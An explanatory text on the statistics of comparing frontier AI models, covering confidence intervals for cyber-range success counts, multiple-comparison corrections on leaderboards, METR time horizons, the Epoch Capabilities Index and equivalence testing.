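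Journalists and commentators treated the first pair of results as a near tie. The Decoder's headline was *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI software, summarised AISI's finding as "comparable to Mythos". Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good and concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. In May, by contrast, CyberScoop called the range results the clearest evidence of a jump in capability.

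The table applies Fisher's exact test to the main comparisons. The last column assumes a uniform prior for each model's success probability.

| Comparison on The Last Ones | Successes in 10 runs | p-value | 95% interval for the difference | Probability that the first model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (April) and GPT-5.5 (first report) | 3 and 2 | 1.00 | −26 to +44 points | 68% |
| Mythos (newer) and Mythos (April) | 6 and 3 | 0.37 | −12 to +60 points | 90% |
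| Mythos (April) and Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 and 0 | 0.21 | −4 to +60 points | 95% |
| Mythos (newer) and Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 and 0 | 0.01 | +20 to +83 points | over 99% |

The intervals come from Newcombe's method, which combines the two models' Wilson intervals. The Wilson interval is 31% to 83% for six successes in ten and 11% to 60% for three in ten. The lower end of the interval for the difference allows for the higher-scoring model's true rate being lower than observed and the other's being higher, so it is 30 − √(28.7² + 30.3²), or −12 points. The upper end is 30 + √(23.2² + 19.2²), or +60. The textbook formula gives an upper end of +72.

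For the last column, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many random values from each model's Beta posterior and comparing them in pairs. The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success divided by the other's. The odds ratio is useful when success rates are low. For example, rates of 1% and 5% are only 4 percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about five.

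The p-values look weaker than the probabilities partly because Fisher's test is very conservative with so few runs. If two models both succeeded 30% of the time, comparing ten runs of each would give a significant result about 1% of the time, not 5%. The probabilities depend on the prior, and a uniform prior ignores how similar two versions of one model are likely to be. With that prior, six successes against three still make it likely, at 90%, that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from slightly lower than the older one's to 60 points higher.

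Both readings in the press went further than the data supported. The difference between two successes and three is consistent with GPT-5.5 being anywhere from 44 percentage points less reliable than Mythos to 26 points more reliable. Whether any result on this cyber range could establish that the models are comparable is a separate question that needs its own test. The data better support the argument in Axios about defenders' head start. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. Two genuine completions show that, within a month of the Mythos announcement, GPT-5.5 could carry out the whole attack, whatever its success rate.

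### How many runs the earlier models had

A claim that Mythos surpassed every earlier model depends as much on the earlier models' runs as on those of Mythos. According to AISI, only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, as Mythos did. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had five runs each at that limit. Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had ten runs each, but of only up to 10 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had clearly stopped improving far below 10 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have helped it.

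The April version of Mythos succeeded in three runs out of ten. Compared with no successes in five runs, that gives a p-value of 0.51, and even the newer checkpoint's six in ten only lowers it to 0.04. But the six earlier models with 100-million-token runs failed all 40 of them, and comparing three in ten with none in 40 gives a p-value of 0.006. This is good evidence that the April version was better than those models as a group. It is much weaker evidence that it was better than Opus 4.6, the strongest of them, because the group's average could be low even if Opus 4.6 succeeded in, say, one run out of ten.

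### Steps completed and the second range

AISI also reported that Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Most of this six-step lead comes from the three runs Mythos completed, so the averages add little to the evidence from the completions themselves. Those three runs account for 96 of Mythos's roughly 220 steps, and its other seven runs averaged about 18, close to the average for Opus 4.6.

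The published averages also imply that the standard deviation of the Mythos runs was at least about 7 steps, which is what it would be if all seven unfinished runs had stopped at the same step. If the Opus 4.6 runs varied by the same amount, the confidence interval for the difference would extend from just below zero to about 12 steps. More variation in either model's runs would widen the interval.

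The worst-to-best bands in AISI's chart can't show whether one model is more capable than another. They usually widen as runs are added, so a model with five runs tends to look more consistent than one with ten. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses five runs per model from this range and scores progress on a coarser scale, with nine milestones instead of 32 steps. The standard error would still have to be estimated from those five runs.

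According to The Decoder's description of AISI's chart, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos both averaged around 22 steps. These similar averages make a large difference between the models on this range less likely than the completion counts alone would, but a reader can't tell how much less likely without knowing the spread between runs.

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished it in three of ten runs. Epoch AI reports zero completions in ten runs for every other model. The difference between three completions and zero has a p-value of 0.21, the same as for Opus 4.6 in the table.

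The two ranges are more informative together. The two Mythos versions had nine successes on The Last Ones and three on Cooling Tower in total, and the newer version had nine of those 12. If the versions were equally capable, the newer one would get at least nine about 3.4% of the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. This is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, though it misses the usual 5% threshold and covers only these two simulated networks. An evaluator who decided to combine the ranges after seeing the results should give the p-value less weight.

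Epoch AI argues, based on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, that the improvement was real. The version in AISI's April report was an early internal checkpoint, and Anthropic's partners received the newer one. Statements that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos were therefore about a version the partners weren't using. Epoch AI adds that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the partners' version were close to the maximum, which left little room to show a difference.

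### Scores on the expert tasks

AISI also tested the models on capture-the-flag tasks. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos on these tasks. The Decoder noted that the gap between the two was within the margin of error, but added that GPT-5.5 might be the strongest model AISI had tested.

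All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks run five times each, or 105 runs per model. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about −10 to +15 percentage points for GPT-5.5's lead. A proper paired interval requires the results for each task, and could be narrower or wider. AISI's April post had put Mythos at 73% on expert tasks, so its own score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

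### A difference that ten runs can show

Ten or so runs are enough when the difference is extreme. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, but two would be enough, since 12 successes in 12 runs against none in two has a p-value of 0.01.

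The success counts can't separate the two Astra models, since neither ever failed a completed run, but their speeds differ. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. When a test is too easy to separate models by success rate, evaluators can still separate them by time or cost, provided they analyse the spread between runs as well as the medians.

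Comparing either Astra model with Mythos is harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the results show the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the article compares Astra's results on Zero Energy with Mythos's on The Last Ones. Because these are different tasks, the results can't give a confidence interval for the difference in the models' success rates.

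### Rankings and many comparisons

A leaderboard implies a comparison between every pair of models on it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five runs per task. Its public results rank 26 agents, but 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours are too small to distinguish from chance if the aim is to compare the agents on such tasks in general. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%.

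Agents further apart in the ranking are easier to tell apart. About 77% of the 325 pairs differ significantly after a correction for the number of tests. The number of tasks is the main limit on separating agents, because each agent performs fairly consistently when it repeats a task. Treating all 52,104 runs as independent would make the intervals about half as wide as they should be, and many gaps between agents ranked next to each other would appear significant.

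More questions make it easier to detect a difference between two models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with thousands of questions. Even with that many questions, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant after a correction for comparing all 36 pairs.

Comparing every pair of 26 agents on a leaderboard takes 325 tests. If all the agents were equally good, testing at the 5% level without a correction would produce about 16 false alarms on average. Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, relaxes the limit at each step, and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

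The looser Benjamini-Hochberg method aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the differences the evaluator reports. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then sets a limit for each by multiplying 5% by its rank and dividing by the number of tests. The evaluator finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The table shows five invented comparisons.

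| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Differences between models measured on small agentic samples rarely remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. AISI's April chart of The Last Ones covers nine models, which make 36 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0014. With ten runs per model, one model would need eight successes against another's none to meet it. The newer Mythos checkpoint's six successes against none give a p-value of 0.0108, which would miss even the 0.01 threshold for five comparisons.

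Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a safety evaluation more likely to miss real increases in capability. An evaluator who cares about one comparison, such as a new model against its predecessor, can name it in the plan before the first run and test it at the full 5% level. The correction then applies only to the remaining, exploratory pairs. Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable choice for those if the purpose is to decide which differences deserve more runs.

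A significant gap on a leaderboard may also have little to do with the model. Each Terminal-Bench entry combines a model with a scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores with four scaffolds spanned 15 points. Terminal-Bench (2026) later fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and one entry's score improved by 12.1%. When introducing version 3.0, Terminal-Bench acknowledged that leaderboard entries had clustered in a narrow range that might not reflect the real gaps between models.

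### Why the top score is too high

The top-ranked model usually owes its position partly to luck. In the earlier example of five downloadable models, each with a true success probability of 30% and ten runs, the best observed score would average 47%. This upward bias grows with the number of models. Among 26 equally good models with independent errors, the top score would be about two standard errors too high on average, and its ordinary 95% confidence interval would miss the true value about half the time.

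The bias is smaller when one model really is far more capable than the others, because it would then come first without luck. It is largest when several models score close together and the top one leads by only a point or two. GPT-5.5 has a similarly small lead at the top of AISI's expert tasks, with three more successes than Mythos in what appear to be 105 runs each.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this bias, because it changes which differences count as significant but not the scores themselves. Partial pooling reduces the bias but can hide a truly exceptional model. The more direct remedy is to run the leading model again and estimate its score from the new runs alone. If the claim is about tasks of this kind in general, the new runs should use new tasks, because the original tasks may also have happened to suit that model.

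## Comparing time horizons and capability indices

Researchers can't use pass rates to rank two models that attempted different tasks, and pass rates barely differ between models that solved almost every task. Researchers therefore also place models on a common scale. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Both come from fitting a curve to test results, so a comparison between models depends on the fitted curve as well as on the results.

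### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known procedure. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it hires skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as:

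success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The exponent b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is S-shaped when t is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of task length takes up the same distance. The probability is 80% at a shorter task length, h/4^(1/b).

On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers give a b of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

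| Human time for the task | 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour | 4 h 49 min | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted success probability | 88% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 33% |

This curve is so flat that the success probability is only 17 percentage points lower for a task more than three times as long as the horizon. A small error in the success rates therefore causes a large error in the horizon. Near the 50% point, an error of 5 percentage points changes this horizon by a factor of about 1.4.

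The choice of success level can also change the comparison. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded, but The Decoder describes its 80% horizon as about the same as those of older models. An evaluator who plans to claim that one model's horizon is longer should therefore choose the level in advance. Very high levels are impractical to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

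Running the same tasks more times would add little precision. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, the task variance is 0.17 and the run variance is 0.08. Six runs per task cut the contribution of the run variance to 0.014, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

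METR's bootstrap allows for this by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs, and fitting a new curve each time. The human times stay fixed, so the interval leaves out any errors in them. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the context of a task than someone who does similar work in their regular job. If every time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between two models' horizons would still be right.

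### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger task suite and new estimates for 14 of the 33 models measured on the old suite. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480), and Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes (170 to 729). Each upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower limit, but on a logarithmic scale the two distances are closer to equal. The natural way to compare two models is therefore by the ratio of their horizons, which is a difference on the logarithmic scale.

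1. The logarithm of 480/117 is 1.41. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so GPT-5's standard error on this scale is 0.360.
2. The logarithm of 729/170 is 1.46, which gives Opus 4.5 a standard error of 0.371.
3. The logarithm of the ratio, 320/214, is 0.402. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.360² + 0.371²), or 0.517.
4. The interval is 0.402 ± 1.96 × 0.517, or −0.61 to 1.42. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.54 to 4.1.

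Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 1.5 times GPT-5's, but on this calculation the true ratio could be from about 0.5 to 4.

That range is probably too wide, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the long tasks in the suite are unusually easy for language models, both horizons are overestimated, and part of the error cancels in the ratio. The paired formula for pass rates also works here, and the table shows the results for several assumed correlations between the two errors.

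| Assumed correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 to 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 to 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 to 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 to 2.06 |

Opus 4.5's lead is statistically significant only if the correlation between the two models' errors is above about 0.84. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so an evaluator can calculate the paired interval instead of guessing the correlation. The evaluator fits both models' curves to each bootstrap set of tasks and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizon ratios. The correlation should be highest for models with similar horizons, because the same tasks determine both estimates. Ten-hour tasks provide almost no information about a model with a ten-minute horizon, so the errors in its estimate have less in common with those of a much stronger model.

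The ratio between two models' time horizons is uncertain even when both are tested on the same tasks. On the older suite, the estimates were 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a ratio of 2.1. With the new suite and evaluation software, GPT-5's estimate rose by 56% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the ratio fell to 1.5. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. Still, a claim made in December that Opus 4.5 could handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5 could would have needed revision a month later, although neither model had changed.

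Particular kinds of task can favour one model. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the older suite, notes that only six of the suite's tasks were between two and four hours long, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six. The critique suggests that this may have reflected Anthropic's caution about potentially dangerous cyber skills, and argues that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. Such an effect would not cancel in a paired comparison, because it would apply to only one model.

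### When a model solves the longest tasks

A time horizon is easiest to measure when a model solves the short tasks in a suite and fails most of the long ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, and the suite's longest tasks are ten 16-hour ones. The table shows the 50% horizon for different results on those ten tasks, estimated by fitting a straight line to the log odds of success.

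| 16-hour tasks solved | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated 50% horizon | 18 hours | 31 hours | 83 hours | 1,150 hours | no limit |

If the model solves seven tasks, one more success multiplies the estimate by 14, while one fewer divides it by less than three. If it solves nine, its success rate on 16-hour tasks equals its rate on one-hour tasks, so the fitted line is flat and never reaches 50%. For the same reason, the upper limit of an interval grows much faster than the lower limit.

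*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

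Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that nobody can tell by how much. The published intervals alone don't establish that it is better. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 is 2.25 times the January figure for Opus 4.5, but Newcombe's method, applied to the logarithms as if the errors were independent, gives an interval for that ratio of about 0.7 to 14, which includes 1, or no difference. Because the errors share a cause, a paired analysis could well show that Opus 4.6 is ahead.

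Bootstrap intervals are especially unreliable when a model solves nearly every task in a suite, because the bootstrap can only redraw failures that occurred. Suppose a model fails every run on k of the long tasks and solves all the others. The share of redrawn suites that leave out all k is roughly e^(−k), which is 37% for one task, 14% for two, 5% for three and 2% for four. The upper end of a 95% interval comes from the highest 2.5% of the redrawn estimates. With three or fewer failed tasks, those estimates come from suites in which the model never fails a long task, so the upper end depends mostly on the shape of the curve. When the bootstrap redraws whole task families, avoiding this problem requires failures in at least four families.

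Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing only one person on each of four such tasks would cost at least $32,000, and METR would have to find experienced programmers willing to give up a month of other work.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The interval is narrower relative to its estimate than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is poor evidence that the measurement is more precise, because so much of the interval lies above 16 hours.

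The lower limit is more reliable because it depends mainly on tasks in the suite. It can support a claim that a model has passed a threshold, such as the eight-hour cyber tier in METR's draft framework, if the suite tests the same kind of skill. A claim that a model is below a threshold, or no more capable than an older model, requires a reliable upper limit, which the suite can't provide.

As models improve, their 80% horizons stay within a task suite's range for longer than their 50% horizons do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, well below the length of METR's longest tasks. Comparing 80% horizons is therefore safer for two models near the suite's ceiling, although these estimates still rely on the fitted curve.

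### The March correction and the November tasks

METR corrected a "regularization mistake" on 3 March 2026, according to its changelog. Regularization adds a penalty for steepness when fitting a curve, which prevents extreme results when there are few data. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat. For a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's horizon appears longer, while the horizon of a model that fails most of the suite appears shorter.

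The size of the error depends on how far the curve extends beyond the data. In the invented example, a slope that is 10% too flat raises the estimate from 18 to 21 hours if the model solved five of the ten longest tasks, and from 83 to 116 hours if it solved seven. METR estimated in its March note on modelling assumptions that its own mistake had an effect of up to 20% for recent models. Becker's figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 probably predates the correction, since 12 hours is 17% lower, within that range. The January horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also predate it.

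The earlier confidence intervals did not reflect the mistake, because every bootstrap fit used the same penalty. An evaluator can check for this kind of problem by repeating the analysis with a weaker penalty and with a different curve, such as one that levels off at a success rate of, say, 95% for the shortest tasks to allow for faulty tasks that no model can pass. If a lead over another model appears under only one of these choices, the evaluator should report that it depends on the fitted curve.

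METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning models were solving almost all of it. On 20 November, METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

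The models failed on some of the new tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Failures like these show where models fall short, but a single curve fitted to both these tasks and the older ones would be hard to interpret. If the longest tasks also need the most judgement, success could fall because of the type of task rather than its length, and the resulting horizon wouldn't be comparable with one from the old suite. METR also has to estimate the length of tasks that are too long to time people on, so errors in the human times are likely to be larger for the longest tasks, which matter most for new models.

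### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI estimates horizons for cyberattack skills, such as reverse engineering and exploiting websites. In its results from May 2026, AISI used an 80% success level and limited each run to 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It computed its 95% bands from 1,000 bootstrap samples of tasks and runs.

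The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five in every run, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. So the upper ends of both models' bands are very high, and the six tasks barely distinguish the models, which differ on only one.

Six tasks are too few to show that a model is at least 80% reliable on tasks of this length. A model that can solve 80% of such tasks would solve all six in 26% of studies, if the six were chosen at random. When a model solves six out of six, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is 61%, and repeating the same tasks would not raise it.

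Without the token limit, AISI found success rates so high that it couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes the comparison fair in one respect, since every model gets the same budget, but it probably understates the lead of the newest models, which benefit most from extra tokens. Evaluators can use these horizons to compare models at 2.5 million tokens, but the gap between models might be different for an attacker with a larger budget.

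The trend across many models is more certain than any single model's horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range doesn't capture all the uncertainty, because AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months. For METR's software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. These similar estimates support the claim that horizons are growing quickly, but they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview has the longer horizon.

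### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which allows comparisons between models released years apart. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the framework, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. In its basic form, the equation is:

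expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The index doesn't use human times, so the software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so only differences between models are meaningful.

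Suppose a is 0.1 on some benchmark, and two models score 80% and 70%. Their log odds differ by 0.54, and dividing by a puts them 5.4 index points apart. The benchmark's difficulty cancels out, as it does in any paired comparison. If the models were tested on different benchmarks, difficulty would not cancel, and a five-point error in the benchmarks' relative difficulty would shift the comparison by five points. Two models with many benchmarks in common are therefore easier to compare than two with few, even if their separate intervals have the same width.

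In November 2026, Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian version of the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Each random draw from the posterior of such a Bayesian model contains a capability value for every AI model and a difficulty value for every benchmark. The differences in capability between two AI models, calculated within each draw, give a credible interval for the lead and the probability that one is ahead. Errors from shared benchmarks affect both AI models in the same draw, so the method accounts for the correlation that had to be assumed for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

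*The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A top score on any leaderboard doesn't by itself show that the model is really ahead of the runner-up, and it is likely to be somewhat too high.

Naam's rule of thumb is that, among the models METR had tested, about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By that rule, a lead of two points would mean a horizon about 32% longer. The rule only describes past models, and Naam warns against extending it to real work. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes inside Google. The horizons implied by the index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The company figures come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't refute a ranking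 based on the index, but they are a strong reason not to convert index points into hours of real research.

### Perfect scores and several abilities

An item-response curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score corresponds to infinite capability. One way to avoid this is clipping, which replaces 100% with a slightly lower number before the analysis. The choice of number can matter a great deal. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% places a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% places it 69 points above. If the index were a simple average over ten such benchmarks, clipping one perfect score to 99.9% instead of 99% would raise the model's index by 2.3 points, which by Naam's rule of thumb corresponds to a horizon nearly 40% longer.

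Epoch's ECI isn't a simple average, and the effect of clipping perfect scores depends on how its statistical model treats errors near 100%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticised the new version on this point. The problem mainly affects the strongest models, which get most of the perfect scores and on which safety decisions depend. An evaluator who relies on a small lead in such an index should recalculate the lead with perfect scores clipped to several different values.

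When the number of questions is known, it is better to model the count of correct answers. Fifty correct answers out of fifty have a nonzero probability under any success rate above zero, so the score doesn't need to be clipped. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is 94%. With the same slope, that limit places the model at least 28 points above the benchmark's difficulty, with no upper limit because a perfect score can't provide one.

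Real benchmarks often have limits other than 0% and 100%. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Fitting a curve with a maximum of 100% would wrongly attribute those lost points to a limit on the model's capability. Epoch AI points out that random guessing earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. The equation can include a minimum and a maximum score for each benchmark, but somebody has to estimate them, and small errors in the maximum matter most for the best models.

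A single index also hides differences between abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extended Barry's approach to four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Models had overtaken every group of human experts on scientific knowledge, but they were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities. Two models could have the same overall score even if one was much better at acting over many steps, which matters more for a network attack.

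Adding dimensions can make the uncertainty harder to calculate. In four of ten runs, the analysis settled on a second solution, which moved the projected dates for overtaking people by a few months to years. Someone who ran it only once could have reported a narrow interval around either solution without noticing the other.

### An index used to measure acceleration

Companies also use indices to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of unreleased models.

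The whole interval is above one, so these data support a claim that progress had accelerated. But the interval includes values above and below two, the factor in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, so the data can't show whether the rate had doubled.

METR's overall judgement was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times, partly because of uncertainties that resampling the scores would not capture. The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that share highly uncertain.

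## Showing that two models are comparable

A study that finds no significant difference between two models may have been too small to detect one. Suppose one model succeeds 30% of the time and the other 60%. With three runs of each, Fisher's exact test cannot reach significance, because even three successes against none gives a p-value of 0.10. With ten runs of each, the evaluator will miss the difference 88% of the time. With 40 runs of each, the chance of missing it is 20%, according to the earlier planning formula. An evaluator who calls models comparable whenever a test finds no significant difference will therefore do so most often when there are the fewest runs.

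Medical researchers have warned for decades against treating a non-significant difference as evidence that two treatments are equally effective. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

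*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 15 findings of "no effect" that a large project in cancer biology had tried to reproduce. The project counted 11 as successful replications because neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect. Researchers can nearly always meet that standard by making the repeat small enough. When Pawel and colleagues required both studies to rule out effects larger than a generous margin, only four of the 15 passed.

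One traditional remedy is to add a power calculation. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, describes researchers who tested for a difference between two formulations of a drug and usually also assessed the test's power. This still allows too many errors, because a study with 80% power to detect a 10-point difference misses a true 10-point difference 20% of the time, and the researchers would then wrongly call the drugs equivalent. The power approach also makes equivalence harder to show when a study is very precise, since a one-point difference between nearly identical drugs can be statistically significant if the study is very large.

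### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure described by Schuirmann. Its null hypothesis is that the models' success rates differ by at least the margin, δ. To reject it, the evaluator has to reject both the hypothesis that model A's rate is higher by at least δ and the hypothesis that model B's is. Suppose the margin is 10 points, and model A succeeds in 128 of 400 runs (32%) and model B in 120 of 400 (30%).

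1. Calculate the difference and its standard error, which are 2 points and 3.3 points.
2. Test whether A could be ahead by 10 points or more. The observed difference is 8 points below that limit, or 2.4 standard errors, so the one-sided p-value is 0.007.
3. Test whether A could be behind by 10 points or more. The observed difference is 12 points above that limit, or 3.7 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.0001.
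4. Call the models comparable only if both p-values are below 0.05, and report the larger one.

The evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If A is really ahead by 10 points or more, a wrong verdict requires an error in step 2, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds for step 3 if A is really behind by 10 points or more.

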